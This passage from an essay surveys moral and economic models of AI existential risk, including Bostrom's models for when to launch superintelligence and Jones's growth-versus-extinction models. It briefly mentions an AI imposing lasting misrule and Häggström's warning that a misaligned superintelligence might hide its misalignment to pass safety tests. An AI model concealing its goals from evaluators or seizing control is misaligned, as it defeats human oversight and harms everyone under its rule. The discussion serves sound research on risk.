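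**The asymmetry** is the belief that there is a reason not to create miserable lives but no reason to create happy ones. It can be part of either a strict or a wide view. McMahan objects that if a child's future misery is a reason not to create the child, future happiness should be a reason in favour, since a great deal is at stake for the child in both cases. But under Roberts's rule, the miserable child's loss counts because the child exists and suffers, while the happy child's loss does not count because it occurs only in an outcome where that child never exists.

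A more troubling objection is that any realistic future will contain some miserable lives. If their misery counts and everyone else's happiness doesn't, ending humanity seems better than letting it continue. Pummer replies that happiness can justify creating people without requiring it. He compares this with a rescuer who would lose both legs by saving a stranger. The cost justifies refusing, but the rescuer may still choose to help. In the same way, billions of happy lives could make it permissible to create a future that includes some miserable ones. It would then be permissible to let humanity continue, but the happiness of future people gives nobody a duty to ensure that it continues. Pummer accepts that there may be other moral pressure to avoid extinction.

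### When people survive under lasting misrule

An existential catastrophe need not kill anyone. An AI system, or a small group in control of one, might impose a permanent and very bad form of rule. Future people would then exist, but their lives would be much worse than the lives of the people who could have lived instead.

The comparison is older than the debate about AI. During the Cold War, people argued over whether Soviet domination would be better than nuclear war, a choice summed up in the slogan "red or dead". McMahan (1986) objected that the slogan was too narrow a basis for judging nuclear deterrence, because it left out people in other countries and, perhaps most importantly, future generations.

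A simplified example shows how much the answer depends on the moral view. In a good future, everyone has a life at 80. Under harsh rule lives are barely worth living, at 10, and under cruel rule they are miserable, at −20. All three futures contain the same number of people, but not the same individuals. The critical level is 20. The table gives the loss for each future person compared with the good future, leaving aside harm to people alive today:

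| View | Extinction | Harsh rule | Cruel rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 80 | 70 | 100 |
| Critical-level | 60 | 70 | 100 |
| Strict person-affecting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wide person-affecting | 0 | 70 | 100 |
| Pummer's asymmetry | 0 | Any added suffering | Any added suffering |

The wide view changes most. On that view, extinction deprives no future person of anything that counts, but harsh rule gives every future person a life far worse than somebody else could have had. On the total view, extinction is slightly worse than harsh rule. On the critical-level view, harsh rule is worse, because lives at 10 lower the total.

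The strict view gives no weight to later generations in any column, because none of those people would have existed under better rule. Even cruel rule gets no weight if existing cannot be better or worse for a person than never existing, as many supporters of such views believe. Adding the asymmetry gives weight to miserable lives, but harsh rule still gets none.

Pummer's objection to the regime depends on what makes lives under it worse. He argues that one should not create Amy with 60 years of happiness and six months of suffering if one could create Bobby with the same happiness and no suffering. By the same reasoning, a regime that tortures or terrorises people is objectionable whoever they turn out to be. His principles give no similar objection to a regime that only deprives people of joys that others would have had.

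An AI developer that combines extinction and lasting misrule into a single probability of catastrophe can miss a morally important difference. On a wide view, a 10% chance of extinction mainly threatens people already alive, while the same chance of lasting misrule also threatens every later generation. So a company that rejects the total view still has to consider future people when it judges the risk of misrule.

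### Reasons for survival that do not add up well-being

Billions of people will die over the coming century even if humanity survives. Decker concludes that extinction only changes the timing of deaths that would have happened anyway. Mogensen points to the obvious difference that other people normally live on after these deaths, and asks why that matters. Some answers do not involve adding up those people's well-being.

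In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) imagines someone who will have a normal lifespan but knows that an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after their death. He thinks most people in this position would feel deep dismay. Few would shrug it off because they would not be there to see it, or try to work out whether the suffering the asteroid prevents outweighs the lost happiness. Scheffler also thinks many of their activities would seem less worthwhile. A cancer researcher may happily work on a cure that arrives long after her death, but she would have much less reason to go on if nobody were left to benefit.

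Part of the dismay is grief for friends and children who would die in the collision. To separate this grief from dismay at the loss of humanity, Scheffler also uses P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which people become infertile and nobody dies early. He thinks many activities would lose their point in that world too. He concludes that, in some respects, the survival of others after our deaths matters more to us than our own.

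This argument gives even a strict person-affecting view a reason to care about extinction, because extinction would defeat purposes that living people already have. It also casts doubt on Glover's pill, since people who knew they were the last generation might enjoy their lives less than the example assumes. But the argument rests on attitudes that not everyone shares, and Scheffler does not claim that they are universal. An AI catastrophe might also come without warning, in which case the cancer researcher's work would still come to nothing, but she would never have known that it would.

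Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, holds that humanity has final value, meaning value for its own sake. Responding properly to that value is a reason to ensure humanity's survival, but unlike the aim of maximising the number of happy lives, it does not call for as many people as possible. Similarly, someone who values tigers as a species wants the species to survive but need not want as many tigers as possible.

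It is less clear what has to survive. *‘Humanity’* objects that the word, as used in this debate, seems to refer to something like a corporate body separate from its human members, and that Frick does not say what would count as humanity's survival. Mogensen adds that if the aim is to conserve something that already exists, radically altered descendants might not qualify. This vagueness matters less for a catastrophe that kills everyone, since humanity would then be gone on nearly any definition. Frick's argument also gives no obvious way to compare humanity's value with the lives that an earlier launch might save.

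Parfit described another group who would agree with him about the two wars, though they care little about the sum of happiness. They care most about achievement in the arts and sciences and progress towards a just world. They would regard extinction as extremely bad because the greatest achievements probably lie in future centuries. A stagnant tyranny that preserved humanity for millions of years would secure some of what Frick values but end the progress this group hopes for. Scheffler's cancer researcher might still find her work worth doing under such a regime, if it let patients have the cure.

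## Counting only people alive today

The case for building superintelligence quickly is strongest if only people alive today count, because they are the ones who will die of disease and old age during a delay. Bostrom makes this case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (February 2026). He calls his approach person-affecting, but he counts only people who already exist and leaves later generations for future work. He weighs extinction mainly against years of life, whereas the economist Charles Jones weighed it against economic growth in earlier models.

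### Surgery for a fatal condition

Some writers compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom rejects the comparison because someone who refuses to play Russian roulette is safe, while people who refuse superintelligence will still die, most of them within a few decades.

In his own comparison with risky surgery, the patient has advanced heart disease. Without a bypass she can expect to live several more months, with her daily risk of a fatal heart attack slowly rising. The operation might kill her, but if it succeeds she gains many healthy years. Whether and when she should have it depends on the odds, how much she values later years and how much better she would feel afterwards. It also depends on whether a more skilful surgeon may soon be available, which corresponds to the hope that safety research will make a later launch less dangerous.

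### Launching now or never

In Bostrom's simplest model, the only options are to launch now or never. Global life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median person is a little over 30, so he gives people alive today an average of 40 more years without superintelligence. With it, he assumes that medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which is about 0.07%. Someone with a constant yearly risk of *m* lives for 1/*m* more years on average, and 1/0.0007 is about 1,400. If a launch kills everyone at once with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy when

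(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97%.

The general version allows life to become better as well as longer. Let *m*<sub>0</sub> and *m*<sub>1</sub> be the yearly risk of death before and after a successful launch, and *q*<sub>0</sub> and *q*<sub>1</sub> the quality of a year of life before and after. Never launching is worth *q*<sub>0</sub>/*m*<sub>0</sub>, and launching is worth (1 − *x*) × *q*<sub>1</sub>/*m*<sub>1</sub>. Launching is therefore better when

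*x* < 1 − (*q*<sub>0</sub> × *m*<sub>1</sub>)/(*q*<sub>1</sub> × *m*<sub>0</sub>)

If life after the launch is twice as good, the limit rises from 97.1% to 98.6%. The limit falls to one third if AI adds only 20 years, so that people live for 60 more years instead of 40. If all 60 years are also twice as good, it is two thirds.

Here *x* is the chance of extinction. An AI is misaligned if it pursues goals its developers did not intend. The chance of misalignment could be higher than *x*, because a misaligned AI might not kill everyone. Bostrom says that, on these assumptions, the tolerable chance of misalignment could plausibly be as high as 100%.

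### How long to wait

The 97% figure comes from a comparison with never launching, which hardly anyone proposes. Bostrom notes that even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want an indefinite global ban, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. The practical alternative to launching now is launching later, and the tolerable risk is much lower under that comparison.

In Bostrom's timing model, safety research reduces the catastrophe probability by a constant fraction each year, while everyone alive has a 2.5% yearly chance of dying (an average of 40 more years of life). If the catastrophe probability is 20%, a one-year wait means that 2.5% of people die who would otherwise have had an 80% chance of a very long life. To make up for this, the catastrophe probability must fall by about 2 percentage points during the year, which is called the break-even risk reduction. When the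 catastrophe probability is 5%, the break-even reduction is about 2.3 points. At 1%, a year's wait is not worthwhile even if it removes the risk entirely.

Bostrom's formula for the best date amounts to a simple rule, which is to launch once the catastrophe probability is no higher than

(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)/(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*)

where *r* is the rate of safety progress. (If the risk falls by a fraction *g* each year, *r* is −ln(1 − *g*).) When the risk falls by 10% of its current level each year, the threshold is about 19%. When it halves each year, the threshold is 3.4%.

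Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% of its current level each year, launching immediately is best because waiting reduces the risk too little. If it falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years. At 90% a year, the best wait is 1.7 years because the risk soon becomes small. With no safety progress, launching immediately is best even at a 95% risk.

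### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

Bostrom next adds a 3% yearly discount on people's own later years. This makes longer waits worthwhile, because most of the promised 1,400 years are far away. Without a discount, the long life is worth 35 times as much as the normal one, but at 3% it is worth only 1.8 times as much. The same discount would weaken the case for caution if it were applied between generations.

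The better life would be after the launch, the earlier the best launch date, but only up to a point, because people also have more to lose if the launch fails. With a 3% discount rate and safety progress of 10% a year, waiting is still best at any risk above 34%, however good life might become. Better lives can also reverse the effect of discounting. If life becomes twice as good, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% shortens the best wait at a 50% risk from 7.7 to 5.7 years, because impatient people want the improvement sooner.

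Risk aversion moves the date back again. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. Bostrom therefore values each extra year slightly less than the one before. He sets the strength of this effect at 0.26, a figure he takes from studies in health economics.

The table shows how the results change as he adds each refinement to the previous ones. The waits come from his tables for safety progress of 10% a year, and the limits in the second column follow from his formulas.

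| Model | Limit for launching now rather than never | Best wait at 5% risk | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years only | 97% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| With 3% discount | 44% | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life also twice as good | 72% | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Risk aversion as well | 61% | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

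A launch on the best date can still be very dangerous. In the last row, a risk that starts at 50% is still 21% after the best wait of 8.4 years.

The risk aversion is also mild. At 0.26, a person would reject the coin toss but accept a gamble with a 60% chance of doubling the value of their remaining life and a 40% chance of immediate death. Many people would surely refuse that too. Bostrom's highest setting, 0.35, reduces the acceptable chance of death only to about 36%.

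### Pausing and testing once the system exists

Bostrom thinks safety would improve fastest after a powerful system exists but before its developers release it widely. Researchers could then study the system itself and use its abilities in their work. In one scenario the system exists today, and the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for 3.6 months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five more years and 2% after that. The first 16 months cut the risk almost in half. The best pause is 3.6 months if the initial risk is 5%, about 16 months if it is 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it is 80%. Each pause ends just as safety progress slows.

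If the system is still five years away and the initial risk is 20%, the best plan in the model is to build it immediately, if possible, and then pause for 16 months. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The plan depends on a burst of safety progress, and Bostrom assumes its size rather than measuring it. He also observes that the leading developer is only a few months ahead, so a 16-month pause would probably need an agreement with competitors.

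The best length for a pause also depends on conditions during it. If nearly superhuman AI led to new weapons or a major war and doubled the yearly risk of death, the best pause at a 20% initial risk would shorten from 16 months to less than 7.

In these models the developer knows the risk, but in Bostrom's last model it knows only that the initial risk is one of seven equally likely levels, from 1% to 99%. Researchers test the system each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. The developer can launch early after several passes but should wait after several failures. In the scenario where the system exists today, testing lengthens the average pause from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. If safety improves faster in the later years, testing shortens the pause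 from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the risk.

These tests are weak, since a system with a 10% chance of killing everyone passes nine times out of ten. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligence may hide its misalignment, which would make a pass even weaker evidence of safety. Bostrom adds that tests help only if the people in charge are willing to change their decision based on the results.

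### Old and young, rich and poor

People differ widely from these averages. Suppose the catastrophe probability is 20% and a woman of 80 has a 5% chance of dying each year. She gains from a one-year wait only if it lowers the catastrophe probability by at least about 4 percentage points. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low risk of death that Bostrom expects after a successful launch. The 20-year-old loses almost nothing from a short wait, so any safety progress makes it worthwhile.

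Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and more to gain from a gamble. Although poor countries have younger populations, he finds that their people still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

The result depends partly on who counts as worse off. Giving priority to people with the fewest years left favours the old and an early launch, while giving priority to people who have lived the fewest years favours the young and a later launch. Bostrom objects to the second approach with an example in which two patients, aged 10 and 20, will both die at age 30 unless they receive a drug that would let them live to 50. There is only one dose, and he doubts that the younger patient has a stronger claim to it.

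A more serious challenge is that a life may be complete at about 70, so that dying earlier is a misfortune but living longer adds little. Bostrom accepts that this view would justify much longer waits, but replies that great age seems unattractive mainly because of illness, loneliness and lost abilities, which the new medicine could largely prevent. Even today, very old people often want to live longer. In a 1998 study he cites by Tsevat and colleagues, more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

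### Why the models are not a policy

Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In the models, one person can set the launch date, but in reality many companies and governments influence it and none controls it.

A badly designed pause could also do more harm than good. It might move the work to less careful developers or to secret military programmes. Computing power might keep growing during the pause, so that AI advances more abruptly afterwards. A temporary ban could become permanent.

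Bostrom finds a voluntary pause by the leading developer relatively attractive, because it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. A government ban could last longer, and an international one longer still, but he thinks both carry a greater risk of never ending.

### Whether AI would deliver longer lives

All these results assume that a successful launch greatly extends life. An online summary, *Nick Bostrom optimal timing for superintelligence*, accepts this assumption but calls it a departure from the ordinary point of view that the paper otherwise takes.

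Suppose there is only a 10% chance that a safe superintelligence extends life to 1,400 years, and that otherwise people live 40 more years. A successful launch then gives an average of 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40, or 176 years, and the limit for launching now rather than never falls from 97% to 77%. The limit is still very high because the small chance of living 1,400 years contributes 140 of those 176 years. With a 3% discount, the same doubt lowers the limit from 44% to about 7%. To accept a higher risk, someone who discounts later years has to be fairly confident about life extension or expect superintelligence to improve life in other ways.

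The online summary also criticises Bostrom for ignoring outcomes worse than extinction. In his simple model, a failed launch is worth zero years. If failure instead meant 1,400 years of life as bad as success would be good, the limit on acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 49%.

The models also overestimate how many people would die during a short wait. A yearly death rate of 2.5% would mean about 205 million deaths in the first year among the 8.2 billion people alive today. The real number is about 62 million, or 0.76%, because most people are far from old age. At this lower rate, if the risk is 20%, waiting breaks even when it reduces the risk by about half a percentage point a year instead of 2.

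This changes some of the results considerably. One case in the model without a discount has a risk that starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. If the death rate among people alive today rises to just under 0.9% over the next decade, the best wait in this case is about ten years instead of eight months, and the risk at launch is about 7% instead of 19%. If the risk starts at 5% and falls at the same rate, an immediate launch is still best. So even counting only people alive today, the case for launching early is much weaker at high risks than in Bostrom's tables.

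### Other ways to live longer

If the aim is to keep people alive, society could fund research on ageing directly or use specialised medical AI without releasing a superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that success by either route would make longer waits worthwhile. He says that if people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence, since most people alive today could expect to live that long.

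He also calculates the best pause if ordinary medicine alone achieved the whole reduction in mortality. In the scenario where the system exists today and the initial risk is 50%, the pause lengthens from 16 months to 6.3 years. If the discount rate is also lowered from 3% to 1.5%, the pause lengthens to almost 15 years.

Bostrom does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, although he models safety progress in detail. In most of his tables, he in effect assumes that it will not happen. In discussion of the paper, he replied that longevity research has been slow so far and that new treatments might be too expensive to reach most of the world. He thinks AI short of superintelligence might speed up the research, which would be another reason to pause late rather than early. But ordinary medicine could matter without matching a superintelligence, since halving the yearly death rate would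 roughly halve the break-even risk reduction.

### Killing some people so that others live longer

The surgery comparison obscures an important difference between separate risks and a shared one. If a thousand patients each have an operation with a 20% risk of death, about 800 survive, but a launch with a 20% risk of extinction kills either nobody or everyone. Bostrom's models treat both cases the same way. In footnote 21 he says the catastrophe probability can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies at launch.

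This footnote has led to an objection. Suppose that a launch would certainly kill 97% of people and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years. The average is 0.03 × 1,400, or 42 years, slightly more than the 40 years that people can expect without a launch. Under the simple model, this launch is therefore better than no launch, and exactly as good as one with a 97% risk of extinction. Yet most people would find this launch monstrous. As in Parfit's comparison of wars, the outcome with survivors (here some 246 million) is arguably less bad than extinction. Anyone who rejects this launch and gives a little weight to future people therefore seems to have more reason to reject the one that risks extinction.

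Bostrom replies that he never meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. The simple model shows only that launching raises life expectancy if the risk is below that level, and his later models include some of the factors it leaves out. He also suggests that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the numbers are the same. Finally, killing most people for the benefit of the rest creates a huge inequality, which some would object to even if everyone had the same chance of surviving.

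He is right about the purpose of the simple model, but the objection also applies to the later ones. In the model with risk aversion, launching at a 21% risk can be the best choice, and it scores the same as killing about one person in five so that the others live longer. The difference between killing people and letting technology advance may excuse a bystander, but it does less to excuse the company that launches the system. The point about inequality is better because it explains why sacrificing some people for others seems worse than sharing a risk, but it does not address the loss of later generations.

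### What life-years leave out

Häggström objects that most people want more than long and pleasant lives for themselves. He expects that if people were asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, most would dismiss the question rather than answer 20%, or even 1%. He cares about future generations himself, and the models do not account for that concern.

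Bostrom considers what people want for their families. A grandmother might prefer a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, but the grandchildren might prefer an earlier one that could save her. He thinks such wishes roughly cancel out. This is plausible for wishes about how long particular relatives live, but not for the wish that humanity continue, which the grandmother and her grandchildren can share. Scheffler's asteroid example suggests that many people have this wish. Bostrom agrees that some do, but says it belongs in an analysis of how to minimise existential risk, which he has not yet done.

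Leaving out such wishes makes people more willing to accept risk. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk.

Häggström calls the restriction to living people "a kind of deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown conclusions that others may use as advice. He also criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent. Bostrom answers that he sees counting only living people as one part of a fuller ethics, or as one group in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly where different moral theories each have some influence. He does not regard it as the correct view overall. He argues that if ethics is complicated, it makes sense to study one part at a time, and that voters and governments rarely give distant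 generations much weight.

This is a good defence of doing the calculation, but the launch dates may change once we also consider other moral theories. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. In Bostrom's model without a discount, purely self-interested people would launch after eight months, at a risk of about 19%. If they were willing to give up a tenth of their expected years for later generations, they could wait almost 11 years and launch at a risk of about 6%.

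## Economic models that weigh growth against extinction

Bostrom counts mainly years of life, while economists more often start from wealth. People who are already comfortable gain less and less from becoming richer, and how quickly that gain shrinks largely determines how much extinction risk is worth taking for growth.

### When to switch the AI off

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance of ending humanity each year it runs. A planner who wants the greatest total well-being decides how many years to run it before switching it off for good. Jones says he made up the risk figure and that his aim is to see which assumptions matter.

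Let *g* be the growth rate and δ the yearly risk. After *T* years, consumption per person has grown from *c*<sub>0</sub> to *c* = *c*<sub>0</sub>e<sup>*gT*</sup>, and the chance that humanity has survived is e<sup>−δ*T*</sup>. To keep the sums simple, Jones lets all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, after which consumption stays at *c* for ever. If *u*(*c*) is a person's yearly well-being, *N* the population and ρ the discount rate, expected total well-being is

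e<sup>−δ*T*</sup> × *N* × *u*(*c*)/ρ

One more year of AI costs each person δ × *u*(*c*), the chance of extinction times the well-being it would destroy. It also adds *g* × *c* to consumption. Each extra unit of consumption is worth *u*′(*c*), so the gain is *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*). The planner should switch the AI off when the cost catches up with the gain, which happens when

*u*(*c*) / (*c* × *u*′(*c*)) = *g*/δ

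The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the average American, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and yearly consumption is around $40,000. The right side is 10%/1%, or 10. As people get richer, each extra dollar matters less to them and a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption, so the AI should run until that value reaches 10.

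How long that takes depends on the shape of *u*. Under log utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If today's consumption is 1, well-being and the value of a year of life both equal 6 + ln *c*. To reach 10, ln *c* must rise by 4, which means people must become 55 times richer. At 10% growth this takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over that time is 1 − e<sup>−0.4</sup>, or about one in three.

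This gamble raises the planner's expected yearly well-being by only 12%, from 6 to 6.7, because well-being rises to 10 with a probability of 67%. The result is also sensitive to the yearly risk. If that risk is 2%, the ratio on the right side falls to 5, which is below the current value of a year of life, and the planner never switches the AI on.

### How fast wealth loses its value

Log utility has a curvature (μ in the Ramsey formula, γ in Jones's models) of 1. It has no upper limit, so enough money can always make up for a given risk. When the curvature is above 1, utility has an upper limit, however much money people have.

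When γ is 2, Jones's assumptions make yearly well-being 7 − 1/*c*. The average American is already at 6 out of a possible 7. The value of a year of life is 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by just 57%. With a yearly risk of 1%, the best choices are:

| γ | Years of running the AI | Consumption afterwards | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
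| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

Most of the fall in tolerable risk happens when γ is just above 1. At 1.25, the value Freeman and Groom recommend for the UK, the planner would run the AI for about 13 years at a total risk of 13%. So a disagreement over γ that hardly matters when evaluating a road or a hospital can change the tolerable risk of extinction severalfold.

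Rich and poor people would also choose differently. If γ is 2, someone who consumes twice as much as the average American values a year of life at 13 years of their own consumption and would never run the AI. Someone who consumes half the average values it at 2.5 years and would run the AI until their consumption had roughly tripled. In *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, an interview from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones says that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person.

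### Infinite wealth and longer lives

A second model in the same paper replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble at launch, after which the AI runs for ever. Without it, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With it, consumption grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite at once (a "singularity"), and the death rate either stays the same or halves. The table gives the highest risk of extinction that the planner would accept:

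| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

When γ is 2, infinite wealth is only slightly better than 10% growth. It would raise yearly well-being from 6 to 7, which would justify a one-in-seven risk of extinction if incomes otherwise stayed flat. But ordinary growth would provide half of that gain anyway, once later years are discounted, so the highest justifiable risk is 7.1%.

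This ceiling does not apply to longer lives, because a second century of life can be as good as the first. Jones discounts future well-being by 1% a year on top of the death rate. Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% raises the discounted length of a life from 1/(1% + 1%), or 50 years, to 1/(1% + 0.5%), or 67 years. A 75% chance of 67 years is worth the same as a certain 50, so the longer life alone justifies a risk of up to 25%, however little people care about money. Bostrom's high limits also come from longer lives, but Jones reaches his with lives of 200 years instead of 1,400.

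Like Bostrom, Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population, though he concedes that distinguishing the two could lower the limits. He also leaves out the option of delaying the launch while safety improves.

### Where future generations enter

In the simple model, how much a planner cares about future generations doesn't affect how long they run the AI. The factor *N*/ρ multiplies both the lives that extinction would destroy and the wealth that growth would add, so it cancels out. If the population grows at a constant rate *n*, the discount rate changes from ρ to ρ − *n*, but it still cancels out.

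This holds only because the model has no growth without AI. If incomes would grow at a rate *g*<sub>0</sub> anyway, and the risk and growth are spread over the years, the planner with log utility should stop when the value of a year of life reaches

(*g* − *g*<sub>0</sub>)/δ − *g*<sub>0</sub>/ρ

The AI's benefit is now only the extra growth, and extinction also destroys the ordinary growth that would have followed. With *g*<sub>0</sub> at 2%, the 40 years shrink to 15 if the discount rate is 4% and to 10 if it is 2%. At 1%, the AI never runs. The weight on future people therefore matters a great deal when humanity would have a good future without the AI.

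In the second model, the results depend on ρ − *b* + *m*, where *b* is the birth rate and *m* the death rate. Births offset discounting because they add people whose well-being counts. Jones sets ρ − *b* at 1% without choosing ρ and *b* separately, so his limits apply equally to a planner who discounts by 1% a year and ignores everyone not yet born, and to one who discounts by 3% a year and counts births of 2% a year.

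The limit changes when a planner starts counting births without changing ρ. Suppose ρ is 1%, γ is 2 and AI brings 10% growth but does not lengthen lives. The limit is 4.9% if the planner counts only people alive today, and falls to 1.8% if the planner also counts births at about the current world rate of 1.6% a year.

If AI also lengthens lives, counting the future more can raise the limit on acceptable extinction risk. Jones lowers ρ − *b* to −0.45% in the case of infinite consumption. When γ is 2, the limit falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if the death rate stays the same, but rises from 30% to 91% if it halves. The birth rate is fixed in this model, so fewer deaths make the population grow permanently faster. Halving the death rate therefore cuts the effective discount rate from 0.55% to 0.05%, which makes the future worth 11 times as much.

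Jones shows that the acceptable risk can be high even without endless population growth. If a fixed number of people are born each year and nobody discounts, doubling their lifespan doubles the population, and a planner would accept a risk of up to 50%. Longer lives help here because they increase the number of people alive at any time. If people had fewer children and the population stayed the same size as it would have been without AI, longer lives would add nothing to the planner's total, although people alive today would still want them. A planner who counts every generation might then accept only the low risks that economic growth alone can justify.

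harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, makes population growth itself the variable. The pseudonymous writer objects that an AI able to double lifespans would surely affect births as well. If AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year, the acceptable risk in this version is 52%, compared with 30% in the original. Giving each additional person less weight as the population grows lowers it to 36%, and a steeper reduction lowers it to 8%. The dispute over the total view thus reappears as a choice of formula, and it changes the answer more than the choice between 10% growth and infinite wealth does when γ is 2 or 3.

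### A much stricter limit

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a far more cautious result. In their preferred case, γ is 1.5, the discount rate is 3%, and AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. Their planner then accepts an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. The limit is 45% with log utility (γ = 1) and about 0.001% when γ is 2. They conclude that a planner with realistic risk aversion would probably avoid building such AI unless it was almost completely safe.

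These limits differ from Jones's mostly because of the value placed on life. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of bare subsistence, and their published limits imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that amount. This looks like yearly consumption in dollars, with subsistence set at one dollar a year. When γ is 1.5, this figure makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, whereas Jones uses 6. With Jones's value, the limit in their preferred case would be about 16% instead of 0.28%. The limit in their model still falls quickly as γ rises, but the model gives little support for a limit below 1%.

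Their results on patience are more robust. Population growth again lowers the effective discount rate. With log utility, a lower discount rate makes the planner willing to accept more risk in an immediate gamble, because the extra growth keeps adding well-being forever. The limit rises from 34% at a discount rate of 5% to 69% at 1%. When γ is 1.5, however, extra wealth soon adds little well-being, and the limit falls as the discount rate approaches zero.

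The timing of the catastrophe also matters. Suppose AI is certain to cause extinction, but only after years of rapid growth. A planner with log utility and a 5% discount rate would accept this if extinction were at least 30 years away. With a 1% rate, the planner would require at least 85 years. Giving future people more weight can therefore make the same planner bolder about an immediate risk but more cautious about a delayed one.

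### What safety is worth to people alive today

The models so far are about whether to build the AI. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that someone will build it and asks how much to spend on making it safer. He starts from the value of a statistical life, which measures what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a one-in-100,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. US agencies use about the same figure to judge safety rules.

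At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than American GDP per head of around $85,000. If the risk is spread over two decades, avoiding it is worth roughly 5% of GDP a year. The calculation places no value on future generations, so even a purely selfish population would have a reason to care about AI safety. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans facing a mortality risk of about 0.3% gave up about 4% of GDP, though he admits that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount.

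These sums give the most that it would be worth paying to remove the whole risk. What people should actually spend also depends on how much safety the money buys. In Jones's full model, the risk of extinction is 1% and arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of it, and a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best budget in this baseline is 15.8% of GDP a year. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

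| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

This model includes future generations as a term added to the value of living people's remaining lives. In the last row, Jones adds one generation the size of today's population and gives each life in it twice the value of the remaining life of an average American, who is about 40.

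Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also runs 10 million simulations that draw them at random, with an initial risk between 0% and 2%. The best budget averages 8.1% of GDP and is at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. In a third, it is zero, either because the risk is very small or because spending hardly reduces it. Counting one future generation raises the average to 18.4% and lowers the share of simulations with a zero budget to 15%.

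The budgets seem too large for the value of life that Jones starts from. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 a person. It lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model appears to include ten years of spending in the calculation of how far the risk falls, but only one year in the cost.

The conclusion changes when the cost of all ten years is included. If only living people count, the best budget at a 1% risk is zero. The best budget becomes positive once the initial risk exceeds about 2.4%. At a 5% risk, the median in the survey by Grace and colleagues, it is about 8% of GDP a year. Counting one future generation raises the best budget at a 1% risk to about 5% of GDP. So when the risk is small, how much future people count can determine whether large safety spending is worthwhile.

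The case for smaller budgets depends on how much the first programmes reduce the risk. Spending 1% of one year's GDP costs $850 a person, which is worth it for living people alone if it lowers the risk by about 0.0085 percentage points. Under Jones's baseline assumptions, it lowers the risk by less than half that much. The baseline is assumed rather than measured, and early safety work could well be more effective, since researchers can do the most promising projects first. In slides from July 2025, Jones lists as open questions how much is currently spent on AI risk and what evidence there is that such spending works.

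## Counting every future person

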